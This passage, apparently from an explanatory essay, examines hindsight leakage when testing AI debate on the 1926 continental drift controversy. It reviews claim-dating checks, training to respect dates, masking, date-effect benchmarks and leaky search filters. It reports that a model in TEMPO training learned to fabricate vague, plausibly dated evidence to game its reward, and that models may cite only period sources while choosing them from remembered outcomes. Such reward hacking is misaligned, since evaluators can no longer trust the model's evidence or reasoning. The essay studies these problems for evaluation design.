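surprise = actual growth next quarter − what professional forecasters had expected

If the model ignores the future, its recall errors should be unrelated to next quarter's surprise, the part of growth that forecasters didn't expect. The simplest comparison found no relationship. Crane and colleagues did find one after controlling for current and earlier growth and for the part of next quarter's growth that forecasters expected. A surprise of one percentage point was associated with a recalled figure for the current quarter that was 0.27 points too high in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points too high in 1990–2024 (excluding 2020). But the relationship didn't appear when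 they analysed 1960–2024 as a whole. They call the evidence "preliminary" and "not decisive", which seems right. It suggests that later knowledge affected the model's recall of the past, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model and depends on the right controls.

### Checking the date of every claim

If a model can't keep later knowledge out of its writing, a separate step can check for it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces TimeSPEC, which does this for forecasts. The model first searches the web for pages from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A supervising model splits those reasons into single claims and works out when each first became public. Without searching, it approves timeless facts and rejects statements of the outcome. It searches for the dates of the rest. If any claim is too late, the forecaster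 searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor checks in the same way. A last step makes the final forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

In the 1926 debate, such a check would pass "light continental rock floats on denser rock" and reject "magnetic stripes on either side of the ridge mirror each other". It might be too strict in places, because Zhang and colleagues treat a vague date as the last day it could mean. A claim dated only "1926" would count as 31 December and fail a cutoff of 15 November.

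The last step is supposed to keep the model's memory out of the forecast, but a language model carries out that step too. Although it is given only approved claims, it retains whatever it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that TimeSPEC doesn't fully block later knowledge. In one task, a model ranked five companies by their stock returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A score of 0.5 means no relationship between the predicted ranking and the true one. The model scored 0.704 with only a date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but they also argue that nobody in December 2019 could have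 foreseen the events that drove those returns. Ordinary facts about the companies may explain why the TimeSPEC score was still above 0.5, or the model may still have been using what it learned in training about which companies did well.

A larger experiment used 1,942 old forecasting questions. When Qwen3.5-35B reviewed its own claims without searching, the influence of late claims fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score barely moved, from 0.195 to 0.201. The Brier scores of two other models hardly changed at all. Leakage may have contributed little to the scores in the first place, or deleting the claims may not have removed the knowledge behind them.

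The percentages for influence come from a measure that Zhang and colleagues designed to show how much late claims matter. They rerun the model with different subsets of its claims and see how far each claim moves the forecast, averaged over the subsets. If φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a late claim and 0 otherwise, then

leakage = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Suppose a forecast rests on three claims with influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is late. The leakage is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. This is more informative than the share of claims that are late, which is one in three.

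But the measure divides up the change from the forecast that the model makes with no claims, and that forecast already draws on the model's memory. A judge that is certain the continents moved will say so before reading anything. No claim changes its verdict, so every φᵢ is close to zero and there is almost no change to divide. The measure therefore works best for a model that needs the evidence, and less well for the judge that most worries a tester, which already remembers the answer.

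### Training a model to respect the date

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026), who also derived the formulas for inflated scores, try to train a model to ignore later knowledge. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned more.

Each training example has a question, an as-of date and the real outcome. The model writes 12 answers, each with a list of dated evidence, some reasoning and a prediction. A second model checks whether the dates are plausible and corrects those that aren't. If even one of the 12 answers contains a late claim, all of them earn rewards mainly for avoiding late claims. An answer with n late claims gets

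reward = e^(−0.5n)

which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two, apart from small bonuses for well-supported clean answers. Only when all 12 are clean does the reward depend on how accurate the predictions are.

Zhang and Stadie trained two versions of the Qwen model on three tasks and measured the share of dated claims that came from after the as-of date:

| Task and model | Date instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO |
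|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ranking, older model | 5.4% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Stock ranking, newer model | 12.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Athletes' salaries, older model | 8.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Athletes' salaries, newer model | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Court cases, older model | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Court cases, newer model | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

TEMPO reduced late claims in every row, from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC did better in five of the six rows, but it has to check every new answer, while a model trained with TEMPO answers in a single pass.

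These figures cover only what the model writes. Claims with no date count as clean. In an early version of the training, the model learned within 50 steps to exploit that sort of rule by making up vague, safe-sounding evidence with acceptable dates. Zhang and Stadie added rewards for citing the listed evidence, for listing enough of it and for reasoning at length, which stopped the visible decline in quality. Their proof that the training converges towards zero leakage has the same limit, because it defines leakage as the number of late claims the checker counts.

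The reward for accuracy creates a deeper problem. The real outcomes of the training questions all date from before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may remember them. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer without mentioning later knowledge. A model can earn that reward by reasoning better from old evidence, or by starting from the remembered answer and finding old evidence that supports it. In the 1926 debate, a model that had learned to do the latter would cite only period sources, but would choose them using its memory of the outcome.

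Zhang and Stadie favour the first explanation. They point out that the trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on the pandemic-era stock rankings, while untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on rankings from early 2026, which were too recent to be in their training data. But the untrained models' scores are what guessing would give. If these models can't rank stocks without memorised information, a score of 0.63 on a period their training data covers looks at least as much like hidden leakage as like skill. The two periods differ, so this isn't conclusive either. A better test would give the trained models the 2026 questions, where their scores should improve if training made them reason better, but not if it only disguised their use of memorised information.

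### Erasing knowledge or adjusting the output

Unlearning is the only remedy here that tries to remove the knowledge itself. It continues a model's training so that the model stops producing chosen facts while, ideally, keeping everything else. Zhang and Stadie give two reasons to doubt that it suits backtests. First, a fact that is off limits for one as-of date is legitimate evidence for a later one, so the facts to erase change with the date. Second, the model can use related knowledge to reconstruct what the training removed.

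The first objection is weaker for a single controversy, because a tester could make one model for 1926 and use it for nothing else. The second is more serious. If training removed every statement that the continents move, the model would still retain the locations of earthquakes, the meaning of "tectonic," and satellite measurements showing that Europe and North America move farther apart each year. Erasing all of this would remove much of modern earth science, and the model might then lack the background to follow the debate. Li and colleagues tested only prompts, so whether unlearning could do better remains an open question.

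Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects the probabilities it assigns to its next word. A tester could train two small models, one on text from before the as-of date and one that also includes later text, and use the difference between them to estimate what hindsight contributes. The correction would be

adjusted odds = judge's odds × (early model's odds ÷ late model's odds)^s

where s sets its strength. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the judge puts the odds that the continents moved at 9 to 1, the late model at 3 to 1 and the early model at 1 to 1. With s = 1, the adjusted odds are 3 to 1. With s = 2, they fall to 1 to 1.

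Unlike a check on claims, this method acts on the verdict itself. But the tester has to choose s, the strength of the correction. A large judge has probably absorbed more hindsight than a small model trained on a fraction of the text, so s = 1 may be too weak. Measuring the shortfall would require a version of the judge without hindsight, which nobody can build. The tester could also get almost any verdict by varying s. And the judge keeps its later knowledge, which can still affect its reasoning before the corrected word.

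### Debaters and judges

A debater influences the verdict through the text it writes, which the tester can inspect before the judge sees it. The most practical arrangement is probably to make each debater date and cite its claims, run a check like TimeSPEC's on them, and send back any speech that fails. Asking debaters to list dated facts before they argue might reduce failures, as it did for Asai's models. The debater still knows what came later and can use that knowledge to choose its period sources, but that is a narrower advantage than being able to describe the sea floor.

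A judge's verdict is a name or a number, so it contains no facts whose dates can be checked. If the judge explains its verdict, a later fact in the explanation would reveal hindsight. But Li's clean traces show that an explanation without later facts is weak evidence that the judge didn't use them. Restricting the judge to approved claims doesn't help much either, because a checked transcript already contains only those claims, and the judge can still draw on whatever else it knows.

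Telling the judge to ignore later knowledge is easy, so a tester may as well run the debates both with and without the instruction. If the verdicts change, something other than the arguments is affecting them in at least one of the runs. If they don't change, the judge may be weighing the arguments fairly, or the instruction may have had no effect. The instruction can also make a judge overcorrect, as happened with the models in Jhang's experiment that marked down an outcome they had been told to set aside.

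Hindsight is much easier to remove from the debaters than from the judge, so many testers will remove it only from the debaters. That can make the measured benefit of debate less accurate. In the earlier invented example, the debater's leak and the judge's cancelled out, so the tester measured the true gain of 15 points. If a claim checker removes the debater's advantage completely, accuracy after a debate falls from 88% to 82% while accuracy without one stays at 73%, so the measured gain drops to 9 points.

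## How wording, names and dates reveal the outcome

A judge that can't disregard later knowledge may still do better if nothing in the case file triggers that knowledge. A tester can try to remove anything that identifies the controversy, its date or its outcome. Modern technical terms are easy to find and delete, but a summary can give away the outcome even if every statement in it is true and fair.

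People call a final defeat someone's Waterloo, so a person who has never read about Napoleon can guess who lost there. The way people write about continental drift contains similar clues to how that debate in geology ended.

### A case file for 1926

Suppose a tester writes a one-page summary for the judge to read before the debate. These phrases would all look normal in a modern account:

| Phrase in the summary | What a reader can infer | What a writer in 1926 could have put |
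|---|---|---|
| "before plate tectonics" | A theory of moving plates replaced the theories in the debate | Nothing equivalent |
| "Wegener, the father of continental drift" | The idea had a future | "the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener" |
| "he could not yet explain what moved the continents" | Somebody later explained it | "his critics think the forces he proposes are too weak" |
| "most American geologists resisted the theory" | They should have accepted it | "most American geologists reject the theory" |
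| "before the First World War" | The writer knew of a second one | "before the war" |

"Seafloor spreading", "subduction" and "transform fault" would reveal even more than "plate tectonics", because each names a part of the theory that geologists came to accept. They began using these terms in their modern senses between about 1960 and 1970. A program could catch the terms by searching for words that don't occur in books of the 1920s, but it would miss "yet", "resisted" and "father", which can also hint at the outcome but were already in common use then.

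Names can also reveal the outcome. Many people today have heard of Wegener, and geologists know Holmes, but Schuchert and Willis are obscure outside the history of geology. A judge who recognises the names on only one side can guess that this side won. Wegener's name would not have given this clue in 1926, when people knew him mainly for his work on the weather and the polar regions.

Emphasis is the hardest clue to remove. Modern textbooks tend to introduce the controversy through Wegener, starting with the fit of the coastlines and the matching fossils and rocks, then giving his critics' objection that he had no mechanism. A summary in this order can be accurate and give both sides equal space, but it presents the other side only as critics of Wegener and reduces their case to the lack of a mechanism, which the judge may know was found later. It leaves out Schuchert's objection to the fit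 and the signs that the north was warm while ice covered the south. An American geologist writing in 1926 would more likely have begun with permanent continents and oceans, and treated drift as a challenge to them.

In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (2025) proposes a strict rule for a related experiment using a model trained only on text from before 1930. Researchers' prompts could not include any information, terminology or ideas from after that date. The ban on ideas is the hardest part to follow because a prompt can describe a later idea in older words. The question "Might new rock rise in the middle of the Atlantic and push the old floor aside?" uses only words that a geologist knew in 1926, but it describes seafloor spreading.

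### Imitating the prose of the period

A tester might instead ask a modern model to write the summary as someone in 1926 would have. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests how well models do this for 1905–1914.

In their first experiment, the researchers had three models continue passages from books of those years. They gave GPT-4o the publication date, an instruction to keep the style, and either one or 20 examples of period prose. They fine-tuned the second model, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, by training it further on about 2,000 pairs of period passages and their continuations. The third, GPT-1914, was a small model trained only on books from 1880–1914.

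A separate program then estimated when somebody had written each continuation. Underwood and colleagues compared those estimates with the program's estimates for genuine passages, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Source of the continuations | Distance from genuine passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o with 20 examples | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.002 |
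| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |

When GPT-4o was prompted to write period prose, a dating program's estimates still clustered in the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning seems to have solved the problem completely, and the fine-tuned model even did slightly better than a model that had never seen modern text. That result is a reason to doubt the test, as Underwood and colleagues do. The dating program probably relies on coarse features of style, so it could miss a modern idea in old-fashioned prose.

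They therefore chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, testing it on the rest, until they had tested every question. Expert readers then tried to pick the genuine passage from four answers to a question. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Perfect imitations would have made each share about 25%, so the readers could still tell the difference. The comparison didn't include GPT-1914.

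Readers found the opposite task, spotting anachronisms in a single answer, much harder. Three experts who judged whether answers were plausible for 1914 agreed 79.4% of the time, but they called most answers plausible, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They often had to look things up before judging. One historian checking a case file will therefore catch some anachronisms, but finding none isn't strong evidence that the file has none.

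An anachronism such as modern prose doesn't necessarily reveal the outcome, and a summary in perfect period prose might still favour the eventual winner. The most worrying finding for a debate test is that some of the prompted models wrote disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*" in up to 20% of their answers. Such a disclaimer in a file on drift would reveal the result.

Later projects separate style from content more explicitly. The grading rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) count an answer as coming from a past era only if the model answers as a person living then. Old-fashioned vocabulary isn't enough. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, tests whether an answer is accurate and fits the supposed writer's social perspective, as well as whether it matches the style. For a case file, accuracy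 and perspective matter more than style.

### Questions that resemble later papers

Another way to look for hindsight in a text is to measure how closely it resembles later writing. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, did this in a pilot study of astronomy. Several systems used papers published through 2020 to generate research questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. A program then compared each question with papers from 2021–2026 and recorded its similarity to the closest one.

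The simplest system was a language model, GPT-4.1, that read 60 old abstracts and listed the most valuable open questions. It had also been trained on much of the later literature. Its ten questions had an average similarity of 0.732, against 0.593 to 0.668 for the other systems. But a judge model that checked the questions against the later papers rated none as answered and nine as partly addressed. Mao thinks GPT-4.1 had picked up the phrasing of the later literature without its specific findings.

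The rest of the paper gives reasons for caution. With 125 questions, the model's similarity was still high, at 0.722, but the judge now counted 15% of them as answered. That was no clear improvement on the 11% for a system that turned randomly chosen old results into questions. Two human annotators also disagreed so often about such labels that the "none answered" result depends as much on the judge as on the questions.

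A generator with no language model poses a more serious problem for the probe. It searched for pairs of old abstracts that disagreed about the same object and inserted the details into a fixed template. It couldn't have learned anything from later papers, yet its questions scored 0.721. This may be because its questions always named a specific object, and later papers about that object would name it too.

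Mao also ran GPT-4.1 on earlier and later periods. Its similarity was 0.717 to 0.724 when the later papers fell within its training period, and 0.703 when they came after. If hindsight caused that drop of 0.014 to 0.021, it explains only a small part of the original gap, which was at least 0.064. The periods also differ in other ways, so even this drop may have another cause.

A similarity probe can therefore show that a text reads like later writing, but not why. To test a summary of the 1926 debate, the tester would need to measure how closely it resembles modern textbooks, then do the same for a 1920s summary of the same points. If the new summary is much closer, the tester has a reason to inspect it. But a low score doesn't rule out leakage, because a single "not yet" can reveal the outcome and would hardly change the summary's overall similarity score.

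Mao's pilot also shows how rewording a question can bring in hindsight. One system generated a question about the planet HD 209458b whose premise was an earlier finding that the planet's atmosphere held unusually little water. Before the test began, human editors changed the question to whether the low figure was real or came from the method of analysis. Later papers found that it came from the method, and this case became the pilot's main success. Mao may be right that the edit made the question easier to test without giving away the answer. But the editors knew the later literature, and Mao accepts that a retrospective test can't fully rule out their influence.

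### Hiding the names

Masking means replacing names, dates and other identifying details with neutral substitutes. In the 1926 file, Wegener might become "Scientist A" and Brazil "Region 4". Researchers have tested masking mostly on financial text, where the aim is to stop a model from using training data about how a company's shares performed.

In an early experiment, described in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether each of a set of news headlines was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They then replaced the names of the company and its main products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. For each version, they calculated the average daily return from buying shares when GPT-3.5 rated the news good and betting against them when it rated the news bad.

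| Headlines | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| From the web, within the training period | 25.08 basis points | 30.97 basis points |
| From Reuters, within the training period | 10.74 basis points | 13.84 basis points |
| From the web, after the training period | 16.32 basis points | 11.09 basis points |
| From Reuters, after the training period | 6.07 basis points | 12.23 basis points |

The masked headlines did better within the training period, though the difference was statistically significant only for the Reuters headlines. Glasserman and Lin think the model was distracted by its general knowledge of the companies when the headlines weren't masked.

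One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. The model called this bad news for Allergan when it saw the company's name and good news when the name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, so the model's answer without the name was right. But the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%, which may have been in the model's training data. A debate judge could make the same kind of mistake by rejecting a good argument for continental drift because Wegener paired it with the idea, since disproved, that continents push through the ocean floor.

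The result doesn't show that masking removed the model's later knowledge. One masked headline still mentioned the delay of "Halo Infinite", a video game that easily identifies Microsoft. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which describes a procedure for replacing names with codes, gives the example of a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers, which is recognisable as KRAS whatever code the file uses. A description of a meteorologist who thinks that two continents on either side of an ocean once fitted together identifies Alfred Wegener just as easily.

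Several groups have measured how often models can identify what masking hides. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) masked transcripts of companies' earnings calls. When a program replaced names, numbers and places with labels, GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. When a model also paraphrased any text that another model could identify, this fell to 9%. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind masked news in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%.

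Numbers can be easier to disguise than prose. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a test of trading on the Chinese stock market that gives models codes instead of company names and a day count instead of dates. Attempts to recover both the company and the date succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. But there were many similar companies to choose from, whereas a masked file on continental drift has only one likely match.

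### What a date adds

Recognising a case doesn't prove that a model uses information about it from training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests for this use by giving models the same economic data with and without a date. The data cover 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026, and each monthly snapshot contains only figures that the US government had published by then. A model writes eight short hypotheses from each snapshot about where the market is heading.

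Each snapshot comes in four versions. The first shows the date and other information that could identify it. The second shows the date but removes the other identifying information. The third, the masked version, removes both. The fourth shows real data with a date that is wrong by 66 months.

Jia chose 11 months of crisis, from the financial crisis of 2008–09, the start of the pandemic and the market fall of 2022, and 36 calm months from 2013, 2014 and 2017. A model's crisis gap is the share of its hypotheses that predict a fall in the crisis months, minus the same share in the calm months. The effect of the date is then

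date effect = crisis gap with only the date − crisis gap with the data masked

Suppose a model predicts a fall in 60% of its hypotheses for crisis months and 30% for calm months when it sees masked data. With the date, it predicts a fall in 75% and 25%. The gap grows from 30 to 50 points, so the date effect is 20 points. (These figures are invented.)

For the false dates, Jia calculates the gap twice from the same answers, sorting the months first by the false date and then by the true one. The false-date effect is the first gap minus the second. It is positive if the pessimism of the model's answers depends more on the date shown than on the data.

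Jia also showed the models masked data and asked them to name the date. The table gives results for all 15 models, with effects in percentage points. "Unclear" marks effects that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Date effect | False-date effect | Correct year from masked data, 2005–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
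| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.2 | 38.5 | Not measurable |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.7 | 34.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.4 | 18.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 31.1 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 24.2 | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 (unclear) | 0.8 (unclear) | 18% |
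| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 (unclear) | 7.6 (unclear) | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Not measurable | Not measurable | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −9.6 (unclear) | Not measurable | Not measurable |

The date changed the forecasts of all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025. It had no clear effect on the three older models for which Jia could measure it. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the date had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 70B but changed the forecasts of some much smaller new models. Jia could not establish whether newer training methods or more recent training data were responsible.

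The false dates had an equally strong effect. Among the most affected models, at least 86% of answers mentioned the false year, and some described events from it. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) had already found that models' forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth usually changed significantly when the prompt gave a false date. A judge model may therefore respond to "15 November 1926" at the top of a file, regardless of the arguments below it.

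A model's ability to date masked data poorly predicted how much adding the date would change its forecasts. Qwen3.6-27B named the right year only 9% of the time and GPT-5.5 always did, yet adding the date changed their forecasts by similar amounts, 19.3 and 21.5 points. Evidently GPT-5.5 had not made full use of a date it could have worked out. So a judge that can name the controversy when asked may not have used that information in its verdict, but the tester can no longer be sure that it didn't.

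Deleting "1926" but leaving in the meeting, the city and the speakers isn't enough for every model. For 13 of the 15, the other identifying information made no clear difference once the date was present. For GPT-5.4-mini, it added 19.4 points, more than the date itself. Jia calculated this after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation, but it is a reason to remove more than the date.

HindsightBench uses false dates to show that a model draws on memories of the period, but it doesn't separate hindsight from what people knew at the time. A model that sees "October 2008" may remember the crash that followed, which is hindsight. It may also remember that banks were already failing, which everyone knew at the time, though the economic statistics didn't yet show it. Jia also measures how pessimistic the forecasts are, not whether they improve, so the date effect can't be subtracted from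 an accuracy score.

When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B with the same weights at higher numerical precision, the date effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6 and was no longer clearly above zero. Anyone running a debate test should therefore audit the judge in the exact configuration that will give the verdicts. A smaller test on government bond yields found date effects in all three models it covered, so the pattern isn't confined to one market.

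A tester could adapt the four versions for debates by having the judge rule on the same arguments with names and date, with the date alone, with neither, and with a false date such as 1966. If the judge favours continental drift more often when the file is dated 1966, the date is influencing the verdict. Measuring this reliably would take several controversies, including some in which the established view won.

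### What the remedies cost

A tester should write the case file in period vocabulary, which takes little work and removes the most obvious clues. A second reader can check it for words like "yet" and for material arranged in the order of a modern textbook. The names, date and subject remain, so a judge who knows about continental drift will still recognise it. Using original documents avoids modern phrasing altogether, but hindsight can still influence which documents the tester chooses.

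Paraphrasing hides more, as Wu's experiment showed. But a modern model may replace period wording with its own when it paraphrases, as GPT-4o did even with 20 examples of the right style. The paraphrase would then hide Wegener's name but bring back the modern emphasis.

Masking and paraphrasing also remove evidence. Wu and colleagues measured this on transcripts from after the model's training cutoff. The model scored each company's risk of having its credit downgraded by a rating agency within a year. When the score rose by one standard deviation, the actual chance of a downgrade rose by 6.1 percentage points with the original text, 4.7 with simple masking and 4.9 with paraphrasing. Numbers and the names of people and organisations mattered most.

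They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that disappeared or that the model replaced with a different passage, and the other 59% to passages that the model still cited but interpreted differently. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign at a failing retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but after masking the two announcements look the same. Likewise, Schuchert's gap of 1,200 miles is a strong objection if the oceans are a few thousand miles wide. If the mask turns it into "a gap of some size", the judge can't tell whether it matters.

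Masking names and dates can also remove useful evidence, so the resulting fall in accuracy doesn't measure leakage alone. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of old disputes with names and dates and on 70% without them. If the same masking lowers its accuracy by 6 points on disputes that ended after its training cutoff, the estimate of leakage is 9 points rather than 15. This estimate assumes that masking removes as much useful evidence from old disputes as from new ones. It also leaves out leakage in any masked disputes that the judge still recognises.

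Disguising the whole controversy is the most thorough remedy, but it also removes the most from the original debate. A tester could move the 1926 debate to an imaginary planet with different continents. But matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on either side of an ocean would still remind almost any judge of Wegener, and taking them out would remove much of the case for drift. The tester could go further and present two unnamed theories, one that explains more observations and another that fits better with known forces. The judge would then weigh evidence in general, without considering the questions that divided geologists, such as whether a land bridge could sink or whether the ancient ice in the south was too widespread to explain without drift.

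Masking a dispute as famous as continental drift well enough to prevent recognition would probably remove too much of the technical evidence. Masking is more promising for obscure disputes, where changing a few names may be enough and the evidence can stay. As with human judges, the tester should ask after each verdict whether the judge recognised the case, and report recognised cases separately.

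## How the choice of cases and documents reveals the outcome

Hindsight can affect the verdict even if the judge has never heard of continental drift, the debaters know only the geology of 1926, and the case file contains no modern phrases. This is because someone who knew how the dispute ended chose it for the test and chose the papers in the file. Forecasting researchers make similar choices when they write questions and search for evidence, and they have measured some of the effects.

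### When being asked is a clue

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and already has the correct answer, that answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that the next five years would bring no discovery. They call this logical leakage. A more realistic example of theirs is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

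They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for this sort of reason. They propose keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers.

The question about continental drift seems to pass, since surveys of the sea floor could also have shown that the continents had not moved. A question asking, as of 1926, whether any coelacanths were still alive would fail. These fish were then known only from fossils, and no search of the oceans could have completely ruled out a living one, so the question would probably be in the test only if someone had found one, as happened in 1938.

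Questions written from later news tend to leave out subjects that had disappeared by then. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But a program that writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question, because newspapers write less about a company that no longer exists. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes the same gap in financial tests, where bankrupt firms rarely appear even though predicting failure is central to managing risk.

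News reports also cover things that happened more often than things that didn't. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster who knows that the questions come from the news should answer yes.

To test how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that dataset and gave it no other evidence. On new questions with four possible answers, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They say that published forecasting systems could have relied on these shortcuts, but don't claim that they did.

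### Searches shaped by later events

Many backtests let the model search the web for pages from before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The top result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that search only because a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Removing later facts from the article would not fix this leak, because it comes from the article's appearance in the search results.

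Paleka and colleagues also searched for "October 7", restricted to before 2022, and got prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East. For comparison, they searched for "June 18" with the same date restriction. The results were largely neutral and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date. These examples are hand-picked, and they describe the influence on ranking as a strong suspicion.

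El Lahib and colleagues measured the more obvious failures of date filters. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus, restricted each search to pages from before the question opened, and had a language model check about 100 pages per question. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

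Some of these were updated versions of old pages, and others had a sidebar linking to recent news. One was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about war. A history of geology could give a similar clue if it reached the 1960s without mentioning the discovery of a sunken land bridge.

The problem was worse for earlier cutoffs. About 46% of pages contained later information with a 2021 cutoff, compared with about 27% with a 2025 cutoff, probably because older pages had had more time to change. A scanned article from 1926 doesn't change, but the web page that hosts it may include a modern summary or a link to a page on plate tectonics.

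Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made a better comparison in *ForecastGym*. They recorded what commercial search services returned while questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. A language model with access to the outcomes checked the results for leaks, and another model used the results to make forecasts. The forecasting model was released before the questions opened, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training.

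| Search results | Questions where the results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched afterwards with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row consists mostly of false alarms and cases where the answer was already public. Exa's filter removed results with late dates but let through those with no date, which were 61% of the total. Discarding every undated page would also exclude many documents, because only 36.8% of those that Tao and colleagues collected had a date.

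Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in AI forecasting. On 827 questions that settled after the models' training cutoffs, late claims had 17% to 19% of the influence on the forecasts when the models used date-filtered search, and under 1% when they didn't search.

Storing copies of old pages keeps out later edits but doesn't remove hindsight from the search ranking. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a test of engineering agents, lets the agents search a stored copy of the web. To check for leakage, Cole and colleagues had a model forecast 150 settled questions. The model did about as well as the prediction market with the stored copy, but beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score with only a date filter, so the stored copy had removed much of the leakage. But searches of the stored copy still slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent after the cutoff,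 about as much as live searches did.

Later readers can also influence what a search returns. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) tested search systems that learn from earlier queries. Letting a system also learn from later queries improved its results by a further 4.1 to 9.6 points, even though the collection was purely historical. The experiment was a stress test that assumed perfect feedback from users, so these figures may not be typical. A digital library that had learned from historians' searches could rank Arthur Holmes's work on convection higher because of his later fame.

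### Backing the outsider

The same kind of selection could affect a list of controversies. People remember Wegener and other vindicated dissenters better than those who were wrong, although a few failures, such as the chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989, are famous too. This impression isn't based on a count, but a tester who lists disputes from memory may well include too many vindicated outsiders.

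Suppose the list has 20 cases and the dissenter was right in 15. A judge who always backs the dissenter is right 75% of the time without weighing any evidence. If the judge instead gives every dissenter a 75% chance, it gets an average Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. An honest judge who always gives the experts' view an 80% chance would score 0.49. The scores on this list would therefore make a fixed rule of favoring dissenters look more skilled than reasonable trust in experts.

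The rule of backing the outsider can also make debate look useful. An uninformed judge who is asked only whether the continents have moved can't tell which answer was unpopular in 1926. The judge will probably learn this from a debate, because the debater against drift has every reason to mention that most American geologists reject it. A judge who guesses without a debate and backs the outsider after one would go from 50% to 75% accuracy, and the tester would record the difference as a gain from debate. To control for this, the tester can tell the judge which answer most experts held, both with and without a debate.

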